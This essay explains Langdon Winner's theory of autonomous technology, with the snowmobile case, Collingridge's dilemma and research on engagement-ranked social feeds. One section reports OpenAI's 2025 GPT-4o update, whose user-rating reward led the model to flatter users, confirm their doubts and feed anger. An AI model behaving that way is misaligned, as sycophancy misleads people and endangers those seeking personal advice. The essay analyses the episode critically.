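# Technological drift, reverse adaptation and the technological imperative: Langdon Winner's account and how well it describes AI

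## What did Langdon Winner mean by autonomous technology?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology has escaped human direction and now follows a course of its own. Novelists, physicists, economists and philosophers have expressed versions of it since the early nineteenth century. In *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gathered these versions and asked what experience lay behind each one and whether any of it was true. His subject, as the subtitle indicates, is a theme in other people's writing, and he uses "autonomous technology" as a label for all such claims, sober or wild.

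Winner admits that the idea of autonomous technology seems bizarre at first. He explains it using Immanuel Kant's distinction between an autonomous will, which gives itself its own law, and a heteronomous will, which is governed by something outside it. Most people expect technology to be heteronomous, governed by human will. Calling it autonomous means that human will does not govern it. Technology can be autonomous in this sense without having a mind, and Winner reads the living machines of fiction as symbols. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground and depend for everything on a machine that their ancestors built and that they now worship. For Winner, the life in such a machine is human life that people have transferred to their devices and then encounter as something foreign.

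The idea can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggested in his memoirs that modern technology had multiplied the regime's crimes. Winner rejects this excuse, but he finds it interesting that readers in Europe and America accepted it so willingly.

Winner's own interest began at the University of California at Berkeley, where he studied political theory during the protests of the 1960s. According to his preface, the university's leaders had come to see it as a huge mechanism for research, training and social service, a view that collapsed when the conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam reached the campus. In December 1964 he heard a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall (Mario Savio, though the preface does not name him) urge students to put their bodies on the gears of an odious machine to stop it. The machine in that speech was the university, an institution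 made up mostly of people. Winner says the speech gave him his first glimpse of his subject and of a difficulty that stayed with him, that one may have to fight institutions one is also fond of. By the time the book came out he was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of the colleagues he thanks there is Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written ELIZA, an early chat program.

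### Apparatus, technique and organisation

By the 1970s, the word "technology" had become too loose to be of much use. Winner compares two editions of Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defines technology as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and the 1961 edition defines it as all the means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. He thinks even the later definition is too narrow for the way people spoke. Because the word was used so loosely, he divides the subject into parts.

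Winner uses "apparatus" for physical devices such as tools, machines, appliances and weapons. "Technique" covers the skills, methods and routines that people use to get a task done. "Organisation" covers technical social arrangements, such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams. He adds a fourth term, "network", for large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances.

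A motel booking, which Winner uses later in the book to discuss the pace of work, illustrates these terms. The computer that checks for a free room is apparatus. The clerk's routine for handling dozens of requests an hour is technique. The chain that employs the clerk is an organisation, and the whole arrangement of motels, telephones, computers and staff is a network. A craftsman could manage with apparatus and technique alone, but in the motel chain each part is useless without the others, and Winner thinks this is now normal.

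The division matters because it counts people as part of the technology. Winner usually has in mind an arrangement in which employees, rules and machines must all work together and no one can change much by acting alone, whereas someone who hears that technology is out of control will probably picture a device.

### The tool-use model

Winner contrasts all this with what he calls the tool-use conception, the ordinary view of how people use technology. In this view, a person starts with an end in mind, compares the possible means, picks one, uses it properly and judges the result against the original end. This view depends on the beliefs that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that technology itself is neutral, so that any good or harm comes from the user.

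Winner calls these beliefs reasonable and thinks they suit a handsaw or an egg beater, but he objects that people still apply them to telephone systems and armies.

Winner argues that technical knowledge is so specialised that each person understands only a small part of it, and most of us are helpless when something needs repair. Few people control a large system either, because hardly anyone has access to all of it. Employees come in at one point, with a set task and a set procedure, and keep their jobs by following it. Consumers come in at the very end, and Winner proposes to call their part "utilization" instead of use because they had no say in the goals or the design. Nor is technology neutral, in his view, because by the time anyone asks whether a system is being put to good or bad use, its builders have already settled how a great many people must behave to keep it running. Winner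 writes that "We do not use technologies so much as live them," since an arrangement that orders people's working days is closer to a way of life than to a tool.

Winner says that the straight line from end to means to result is the exception in practice, but he supports this with examples rather than a count. He also sets a very high bar for "use". If using a thing means having a hand in its conception, its operation and its results, then hardly anyone has ever used a road. Somebody who telephones a friend is still using the telephone in an ordinary sense, and Winner says he is not denying such cases. His argument does support a narrower but useful claim. In a large system, asking who used it and for what purpose will often fail to explain the outcome, because nobody had the role that the question assumes.

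### What he does not claim

Some critics rejected all talk of runaway technology, and Winner quotes one of them near the start of his book. Seymour Melman, who studied the American military economy, held that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He thought that describing people as in the grip of a weapons system meant giving up on finding the officials who decide and how they do it. The historian Leo Marx made a related objection in 2010. According to the blog that hosts the essay *Reframing Technocracy*, he argued that writers who treat technology as a cause hide the relations between people that are the real cause.

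Winner acknowledges that his approach is one-sided and that notions of autonomous technology have sometimes been associated with fascist philosophies. He defends the approach by arguing that people who ask only who is in charge overlook some real questions.

Winner also limits his claim. He writes that nobody in the literature thinks technical means have become entirely separate from human wants. Even Jacques Ellul, the French social theorist who took the most extreme position, describes people as desiring, thinking and deciding at each step. Winner speaks of a "crisis of steering" in which the car still has a driver, but the relation between driver and car is sometimes not what the tool-use model would lead one to expect. Elsewhere he invites readers to send him lists of technological changes that people truly chose, and promises to agree with them.

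When Winner says that technological change is out of control, he means both a process in the world and people's readiness to let that process run with little interference. On his account, then, people partly permit the loss of control, and they can change their readiness to do so.

### Three mechanisms, in two parts of the book

Technological drift is change that accumulates from the unintended consequences of many separate innovations, without anyone choosing the overall result. The technological imperative is the requirement that people rebuild a technology's surroundings to provide what it needs to work. Reverse adaptation occurs when people adjust their ends to match the character of the available means.

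Winner discusses drift and the imperative at the end of chapter 2, "Engines of Change", which deals with new technologies entering a society. He discusses reverse adaptation at the end of chapter 5 and the beginning of chapter 6, after turning to large systems that are already built and running. Change was never the part of the subject that interested him most. He says in the introduction that if invention stopped altogether, we would still face a host of problems about what technology means in human life. By chapter 5 he is openly impatient with the study of side effects, which he suspects tends to end in a call for one more layer of technique. In his later theory he therefore relies least on drift, though it is probably the most familiar of the three ideas to people who follow technology news. He returns to the imperative in chapter 6, where he treats it as a matter of politics.

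### Whose theory is it?

It can be hard to tell Winner's own views in *Autonomous Technology* from those he is explaining. He says he aims in chapters 5 and 6 to build a theory from existing writings, extending and clarifying their arguments where that seems useful. His main sources include Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Lewis Mumford, with Karl Marx as an earlier influence. He also draws heavily on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's work on planning by large corporations.

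Winner's treatment of Marx and Ellul shows the difficulty. Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster with the worker as its appendage, yet he insisted that it had a master, the capitalist who owned the machinery and profited by it. Ellul thought the master had become unnecessary, since anyone in charge would have to follow the same course. Winner cites Edgar Allan Poe, who in the 1830s studied a famous chess-playing automaton and correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. Winner remarks that a present-day Poe would probably find nobody there. He is explaining here how Ellul and Marcuse differ from Marx, so it would be a mistake to quote the remark as his own view.

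Winner's own opinions are clearest where he disagrees with his sources. He calls Ellul a reductionist whose arguments no contrary example could refute. He follows Galbraith on corporate planning but mocks Galbraith's hope that university intellectuals will rescue society's purposes from the corporations. His most important disagreement is with the prediction, made in much of the literature, that technical systems would go on merging until a single central government ran them all. Winner thinks this does not follow, because several large systems, each able to change goals to suit its own needs, would have both the motive and the power to resist a merger. Asked whether he believes technology is out of control, he answers that it depends on which specific claim is meant, and leaves the reader to judge.

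### Technocracy without technocrats

Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts (engineers, scientists and planners) who take over decisions that once belonged to politicians and voters. To find out whether a country is a technocracy in this sense, researchers look for the experts and check whether they hold power. Winner reports that studies of this kind had given mixed results. He suggests that the researchers had been asking who governs when they should also have asked what governs. *Reframing Technocracy* treats this change of question as the central point of this part of the book.

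In chapter 6, Winner redefines technocracy as the joint effect of the technological imperative and reverse adaptation on public life, when a whole society faces the two as overwhelming necessity. The decision-makers need no technical training, and their class and personal interests matter little, because any intelligent person in their position would have to make the same kind of decision, given accurate information about the systems the society already depends on. His examples are the "need" for an ever larger supply of electricity and the endless campaign for a new manned bomber. In such cases, he says, officials commit large resources because an existing system seems to require it, not because anyone deliberately chose the result.

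If Winner is right, replacing the people in charge would change little. This is the theory's boldest claim, and it contradicts Melman. Winner thinks it could be tested, though he grants that precise measures would be hard to devise. People in power often say they have no choice when they do, so an observer applying the definition has to find out what would have happened if they had refused.

### The AI terms

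A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material in response to a request. Its makers train it rather than writing rules for each answer. They run an enormous body of examples through it and adjust the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until it predicts such material well. They then train it further to steer it towards the answers they want. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

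A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Developers need data centres to train a model and then to run it each time somebody sends a request.

In Winner's terms, the data centre is apparatus, training methods are technique and the developer is an organisation. The model fits these categories less neatly because it is neither a physical device nor a routine that people carry out.

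AI companies call software "autonomous" when it carries out a long task without a person approving each step. Such software might stay entirely under its owner's direction, and then it would not be autonomous in Winner's sense. A programme of building data centres might be autonomous in his sense, even if it involved no such software, if the people paying for it could no longer say what purpose it served or how they would stop.

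## How do unintended consequences become technological drift?

Winner illustrates drift with an oil spill. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his designers decided how to build the ships and how the crews would work. When a badly built tanker breaks up and spreads oil over a beach, Winner objects to saying that society chose this risk when it chose the ships, because most of us do not remember being consulted. A few people made choices that bound everyone else, and even they chose only parts of the outcome. The rest came from decades of technical and social change, in which people kept making partial adjustments to what others had already done.

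Writers who described such changes often called them technological determinism. The economist Robert Heilbroner had limited that term to a historical period in which technical change is no longer restrained but the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. Winner suggests that "drift" is a better name for this condition because it doesn't lead to a fixed destination.

Winner finds much the same story in a wide range of writers. In it, people develop many technologies, each for a narrow set of reasons. The technologies then affect one another in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and unless the danger is extreme, hardly anyone has the means to regulate the combined result.

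### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

Winner's fullest example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied reindeer herders in Sevettijärvi, in far northern Finland. The herders were Skolt Sámi, whom Winner calls Skolt Lapps, and until the 1960s they worked with dogsleds and skis. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area and used it for fishing trips. The herders soon bought snowmobiles too, to herd faster and more efficiently.

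The snowmobiles were so fast that the herders could do the annual roundup in a single operation. They therefore no longer stayed close to the animals through the winter, and the reindeer, which had been fairly tame, went wild. After that, it took an organised group of snowmobiles to round them up. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families had to sell animals to pay for buying and maintaining snowmobiles, and some eventually gave up herding.

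Some Skolts learned to handle the machines and to manage in a money economy, and they could afford the washing machines, telephones and chainsaws that people were coming to regard as necessities. Others, whose skills belonged to the old way of herding, went to work for wages or became unemployed, which nobody in the community had been before. According to Winner, a highly egalitarian society became a hierarchical one almost overnight.

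Winner uses the case to distinguish choosing from adapting. The Skolts chose the snowmobile and knew what they wanted it for. But once the reindeer had gone wild, a family that preferred skis could no longer herd in the old way, so buying a machine was an adaptation to what other families had done. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone could explain the outcome, and stressed that individuals differed in how well they coped.

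Later fieldwork confirms the decline in herding but makes its causes less clear. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, draws on fifteen months of living and working in Sevettijärvi. In 1951 all the Skolts there got at least part of their living from reindeer, but by 2002 only 25% of the 220 Skolts were involved in herding. Itkonen blames both mechanisation and the concentration of the herds in fewer hands, which the Finnish state encouraged. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state subsidised owners of larger herds and gave nothing to those with fewer than 80 animals, although 85% of the local herders objected. The subsidy policy was not drift, since officials chose it and the people affected opposed it at the time. But the subsidies came late in the period, so they can explain only a small part of the decline up to 2002.

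The snowmobile had much less effect in Russia. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, reports that reindeer nomads there had snowmobiles from the 1970s but mostly kept using reindeer to pull their sledges. Soviet planners favoured helicopters and large tracked vehicles, and collective farms issued snowmobiles to work teams instead of individuals. Distances were long, and fuel and spare parts were hard to get. The nomads also already sat while they worked, whereas Sámi herders in Finland had been running after their animals on skis. Stammler admits that his evidence is anecdotal, because he collected it during research on other subjects. But herders took up the snowmobile more widely around Murmansk, where the roads, towns and fuel supply resemble those of the Nordic countries, which fits his explanation.

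Stammler concludes that writers overstate the case when they credit mechanised transport alone with changing the Arctic. This does not refute Winner, who never claimed that a machine alone determines its effects. But it does suggest that someone in Sevettijärvi could have asked useful questions early on, such as who would own the snowmobiles and how poorer families would pay for petrol. It also matters who was in a position to ask. In Utsjoki, another herding district in Finnish Lapland, Müller-Wille found that snowmobiles spread especially fast because their promoters were leading reindeer herders with strong influence in the local reindeer association. A decision described as a community's choice may therefore have been made by its most powerful members.

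### Why the people affected organise too late

In the standard American theory of interest-group politics, which goes back to James Madison, people notice that something affects them, organise, and compete with other groups for what they want. The theory assumes that people can tell when their interests are at stake. Winner points out that the effects of new technology are often unforeseen and fast, and sometimes irreversible. A group that might have opposed a change forms only after the change has taken hold, when it can do little except ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", because people try to close the door after the horses have left. His examples are pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology.

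The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a society could control a technology early on but does not yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive.

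Collingridge adds to Winner's explanation of why the losers turn up late by showing why a government that was paying attention all along would also have trouble. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article that checks the dilemma against some forty years of experience, explains the political part. While the harm is still uncertain, companies and users build their plans around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it, so the latecomers face opponents who are already organised.

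Much of Collingridge's work is about ways round his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that other scholars often cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, a system made of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few very large plants that need specialised infrastructure. The general aim is "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct a decision after it turns out badly.

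This is a serious reply to the argument from drift because it does not depend on predicting the future. In Sevettijärvi it might have meant keeping some herds under the old winter routine until the herders had seen what the chases did to the animals. Without such a precaution, going back was very hard. Stammler cites Pelto's finding that even Sámi without machines borrowed them from richer neighbours rather than return to muscle power.

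### Could anyone have foreseen it?

By the 1970s "unintended consequences" had become a popular explanation for everything that had gone wrong with technology. Winner is suspicious of it, partly because the idea is very old. He quotes a poem by Solon of Athens, who warned that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. The philosopher Hannah Arendt developed the same point, arguing that every action takes place among other people, whose reactions set off further reactions, so the results have no natural limit. Charles Babbage, for example, had no idea what people would later do with calculating machines. On this view we will never foresee every effect, however carefully we plan.

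But Winner does not think this excuses very much. He says people could have foreseen and avoided many of the ills they now call unintended, including urban noise, which a city could have limited before it damaged anyone's health. So he needs an explanation other than the world's complexity for why nobody acted.

The sociologist Robert Merton had offered several in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He listed five sources of such consequences:

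- Ignorance: people do not have the knowledge they would need.
- Error: they misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- "Imperious immediacy of interest": they want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the others.
- Basic values: they feel bound to act in a certain way, whatever follows.
- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes people's behaviour and so makes itself false.

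Only ignorance clearly covers effects that nobody could have known about. City noise looks more like a case of immediate interest, since people wanted the traffic and building work and did not think much about the sound.

Winner adds a source of his own, a whole society's attitude to invention. "Unintended consequences are not not intended," he writes, meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. He says that until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had heard of taking precautions when a new technology came into use.

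Winner also argues that people count on effects they have not planned. Anyone who backs a new technology hopes it will have more uses than its inventor thought of, and accepts that it will probably cause some damage. If technologies only did what their makers had in mind, we would live in a much more limited world. People therefore have a reason not to ask too early where an invention is leading. Winner calls the result "voluntary determinism", in which change proceeds without direction because people have agreed, mostly without saying so, to leave it alone.

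Winner's evidence for this agreement is how people react to anyone who questions it. He cites a National Academy of Sciences report that recommended studying the effects of technology in advance. Its writers still kept assuring readers that they did not want to restrain technology, and Winner compares these assurances to a ritual oath. The habit persists in European Union research policy, which Genus and Stirling find generally treats innovation as good in itself, regardless of its kind or the alternatives it might shut out.

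Winner is less convincing when he claims that technology is *most* productive when nobody foresees or controls its full results. He gives no measure of productivity and compares no cases. Civil aviation fits this claim poorly, because engineers and regulators work hard to anticipate what might go wrong, and air travel is still very useful. He could answer, correctly, that they control crashes but not the wider effects of cheap flights. Even so, aviation shows that a society can tightly control some consequences of a technology without giving up its benefits.

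The word "unintended" can also mislead. In "Unintended but not unanticipated consequences" (2015), the political scientist Frank de Zwart objected that social scientists had gradually replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the two words meant the same thing. A patient who takes a drug knowing it will make her sick anticipates the sickness but does not intend it. De Zwart argues that governments and companies often act in the same way. They foresee a bad side effect, would prefer to avoid it, and go ahead anyway. Calling the effect "unintended" without adding that it was foreseen suggests that it took everyone by surprise.

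This objection applies only partly to Winner. He separates effects that nobody could have foreseen from those that somebody could have, and he notices that people put up with bad side effects as necessary evils. But he also switches between "unintended" and "unanticipated" without comment, and he does not ask whether officials failed to consider city noise or considered it and decided that quiet would cost too much. If they did decide that, Seymour Melman was right to tell critics of technology to find the officials responsible.

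Some cases fall in between. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take. Political pressure pushes the authorities towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates year after year, and the fleet takes too many. The officials do not exactly foresee the collapse of the stock, but they have good reason to worry about it.

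A change may feel like drift to the people who live with it even if it happened another way. Finding out how it came about requires evidence of who knew what and when, which researchers have looked for in the cases of leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

### Is technology assessment a cure?

In the 1970s the favoured remedy for drift was technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects before it spreads, so that governments and citizens can act in time. Its supporters wanted more of this research, and they wanted to tell people about interests they did not yet know they had. The National Academy report observed that people presume a technology harmless partly because no institution has the job of making the strongest possible case against it. This seemed to imply that someone should create one.

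Technological change is out of control, Winner says, and he mocks reformers for proposing more data, more funding and "an alarm clock under the pillow". He argues that they misunderstand drift as a lack of information, which better studies and livelier interest groups could correct. If people generally prefer not to know where technology is taking them, better studies will not make much difference.

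On the narrow question of assessment, experience has mostly supported Winner. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal assessments have rarely guided decisions about risk in advance. Assessors have tended to move on to easier questions, or the assessments have turned into paperwork. A more recent movement, responsible innovation, tries to do better by involving the public early and asking what a technology is for. Genus and Stirling report a familiar criticism that these exercises stay at the margins while other people make the main commitments elsewhere, often even earlier.

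But societies have controlled many side effects without successful assessments. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most of the environmental and safety record of the industrial democracies as a success, although regulators usually acted late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but the clean-up did happen, because chemists already understood what comes out of an exhaust pipe even when the engine is new. The article also cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. Control came too late for a great many people, but it still prevented thousands of deaths a year. Winner is right that the losers organise after the damage has started, but he underrates how much they can then achieve.

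Catching up in this way works only if the damage builds slowly and people can undo it. Where a single failure might be disastrous, as in aviation and nuclear power, engineers have instead built several layers of protection into the equipment and the daily routines. To do this, they needed general agreement that the danger was real, but not a perfect forecast.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* is much less optimistic about harms that depend on how people respond to a technology. Chemistry does not help predict what teenagers will do with smartphones or how personalised feeds will affect their readers, and a government that wants to limit the harm may have to interfere with people's private behaviour. The snowmobile is another example, since most of its effects on the Skolts came through money, status and work. Winner's pessimism therefore holds up better for these social effects than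 for pollution, although pollution was one of his main examples.

The article adds another group of hard cases, including artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, in which a single name covers so many different activities that rules aimed at the name are likely to miss the danger. A rule for "AI" may restrict harmless programs and leave out risky ones, and a developer may be able to avoid it by slightly changing what the program does.

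## Are engagement-optimised feeds and chatbots cases of drift?

An engagement-optimised feed is a stream of posts or videos that a social media company ranks for each user by how likely that user is to watch, click or reply. Older feeds showed posts from the accounts people followed, newest first. Critics often describe angrier politics and teenagers who cannot put their phones down as unintended effects of the companies' efforts to keep people on the newer feeds for longer. On that description, feeds look like a clear case of drift.

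Nobody was in charge of what snowmobiles did to Sevettijärvi, but a feed belongs to one company, whose engineers constantly measure what users do with it and can change it overnight. Whether the company intended the harm therefore matters less than whether it foresaw the harm, or found out later and carried on.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender is the program that orders a feed. For each post it could show, it predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. Twitter's recommender in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

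The recommender then multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction. It adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. With only two kinds of reaction, the sum is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose a recommender has to choose between a friend's holiday photograph and an angry post about immigration, and a like always counts as 1.

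| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Angry post | 5% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The photograph ranks above the angry post when a reply counts twice as much as a like, but the order reverses once a reply counts more than 3.75 times as much. An engineer who raised the weight given to replies might only have wanted more conversation between friends, without thinking about immigration or anger.

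### Decisions at YouTube and Facebook

The companies arrived at their weights through a series of decisions, some meant to fix earlier ones. In 2012 YouTube stopped relying so heavily on clicks and began to favour videos that people watched for longer. Ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Favouring watch time was a reasonable correction, but it also gave video makers a reason to keep people watching for as long as possible.

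In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to give more weight to comments and other exchanges, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its managers were worried that people were scrolling passively through videos and news. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In them, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and that publishers and political parties were altering their posts to suit it. The newspaper also reported that Zuckerberg had resisted some of the fixes his staff proposed. Facebook replied that partisan division in America was much older than its platform.

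This looks like drift only up to the point when Facebook's researchers reported the problem. Until then, managers may well not have expected parties to become more negative, and that effect depended on many outsiders adjusting to a new rule, much as the Skolt families adjusted to each other's snowmobiles. After the report, keeping the weights was a decision, and managers could claim at most that they didn't intend the harm, not that they hadn't anticipated it.

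### What the experiments found

Staff warnings are weaker evidence than an experiment, and it is hard to separate the effects of ranking from users' own choices. For example, Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had earlier thought that YouTube's recommender led viewers to political extremes.

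In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for an experiment. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed, then asked the person to judge them all in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side.

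Overall, the users rated the ranked feed's tweets very slightly higher than the newest ones, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company could easily have concluded that they also liked the political tweets it showed them.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger in the feed, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When people have a choice, they apparently also ask for some of what critics blame on engagement ranking.

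Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, which may not last. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for longer effects during the 2020 American election. Working with Meta, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which means hostility towards people in the opposing party.

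In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation. They studied 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. Participants used X as normal for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

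People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers say each change equals roughly three years of the rise in partisan dislike in America. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the estimates are imprecise (the range for the warmer group is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees). Still, the change to people's feeds lasted only a week, and it had no statistically significant effect on how long they spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If that holds in larger tests, a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, and its managers would have less excuse for not doing so.

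Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. The experiment had no significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people said they supported.

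Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they kept following after the ranking stopped. This might also explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect when they turned ranking off, since their participants had already been using ranked feeds. However, people who had chosen the newest-first feed before the experiment may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

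Twitter's ranking already tilted to the right before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Twitter's staff and outside academics on about 2 million users. Ranking boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, though the researchers found no evidence that it boosted extreme groups. Twitter's managers had no obvious reason to want this at the time, so it is a good candidate for drift. But the company's staff helped discover the tilt, and anyone who kept the ranking after that knew about it.

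The experiments disagree about polarisation partly because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed nearly unchanged. A newest-first feed changes the whole feed, and on Facebook and Instagram it added more politics while removing other material. Gauthier and colleagues mainly found that opinions moved in one direction, which can happen without people disliking their opponents more. The anger that Milli and colleagues detected may fade soon after someone closes the app. Piccardi and colleagues found that their changes affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

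All these researchers changed the feed for a small number of people, while everyone else went on writing for the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people post, and that comparing two feeds on the same platform cannot measure this effect. Facebook's researchers worried about it in 2018 and after. Of ranking's effects, it is the most like drift, because it comes from many people adapting to each other, and it remains largely unmeasured.

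### The sycophantic chatbot

Developers train chatbots with something like the weighted sum in a feed. After a model has learned from examples, it writes answers to many requests, and a training program scores each answer using several reward signals. These might cover whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The program then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

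On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes involving memory, newer data and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

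This resembles drift on a very small scale, since OpenAI combined separate improvements and got a result it did not want. But one company made all the changes and could test them together before release. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Yet none of its pre-launch checks tested for it. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but managers released it anyway because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

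In Merton's terms this was mostly error, since OpenAI trusted measures that had worked well before. Ignorance played a smaller part. The company did not foresee how strongly these changes would combine, but it knew that users' approval could favour agreeable answers and what its testers had said. It also corrected the mistake quickly. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and the next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

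OpenAI was slower to notice that its users had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen much less of a year earlier. Millions of people found this new use for a general tool without anyone at OpenAI having to plan it, and flattery that might only have been annoying in a coding assistant became risky for someone in distress. This part of the episode fits Winner's account better than the training error does.

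A chatbot company might also favour models that keep people coming back, as the makers of feeds have done. In its longer account, OpenAI does not mention training GPT-4o for this purpose, though it lists usage patterns among the things it measures when testing a model on a small group of users. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported, citing employees, that the sycophantic version had done well in such a test partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. If so, return visits influenced which version OpenAI released, even if they were not part of any reward signal. A company that keeps choosing between versions in this way could unintentionally build a chatbot that people find hard to stop using.

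### What courts and regulators have found

In the United States, a lawsuit over compulsive use produced evidence about what managers knew. Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, said that this had led to depression and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

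American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The judge therefore had the jurors ignore the content Kaley saw and consider features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed her troubles on a turbulent home life, and YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media.

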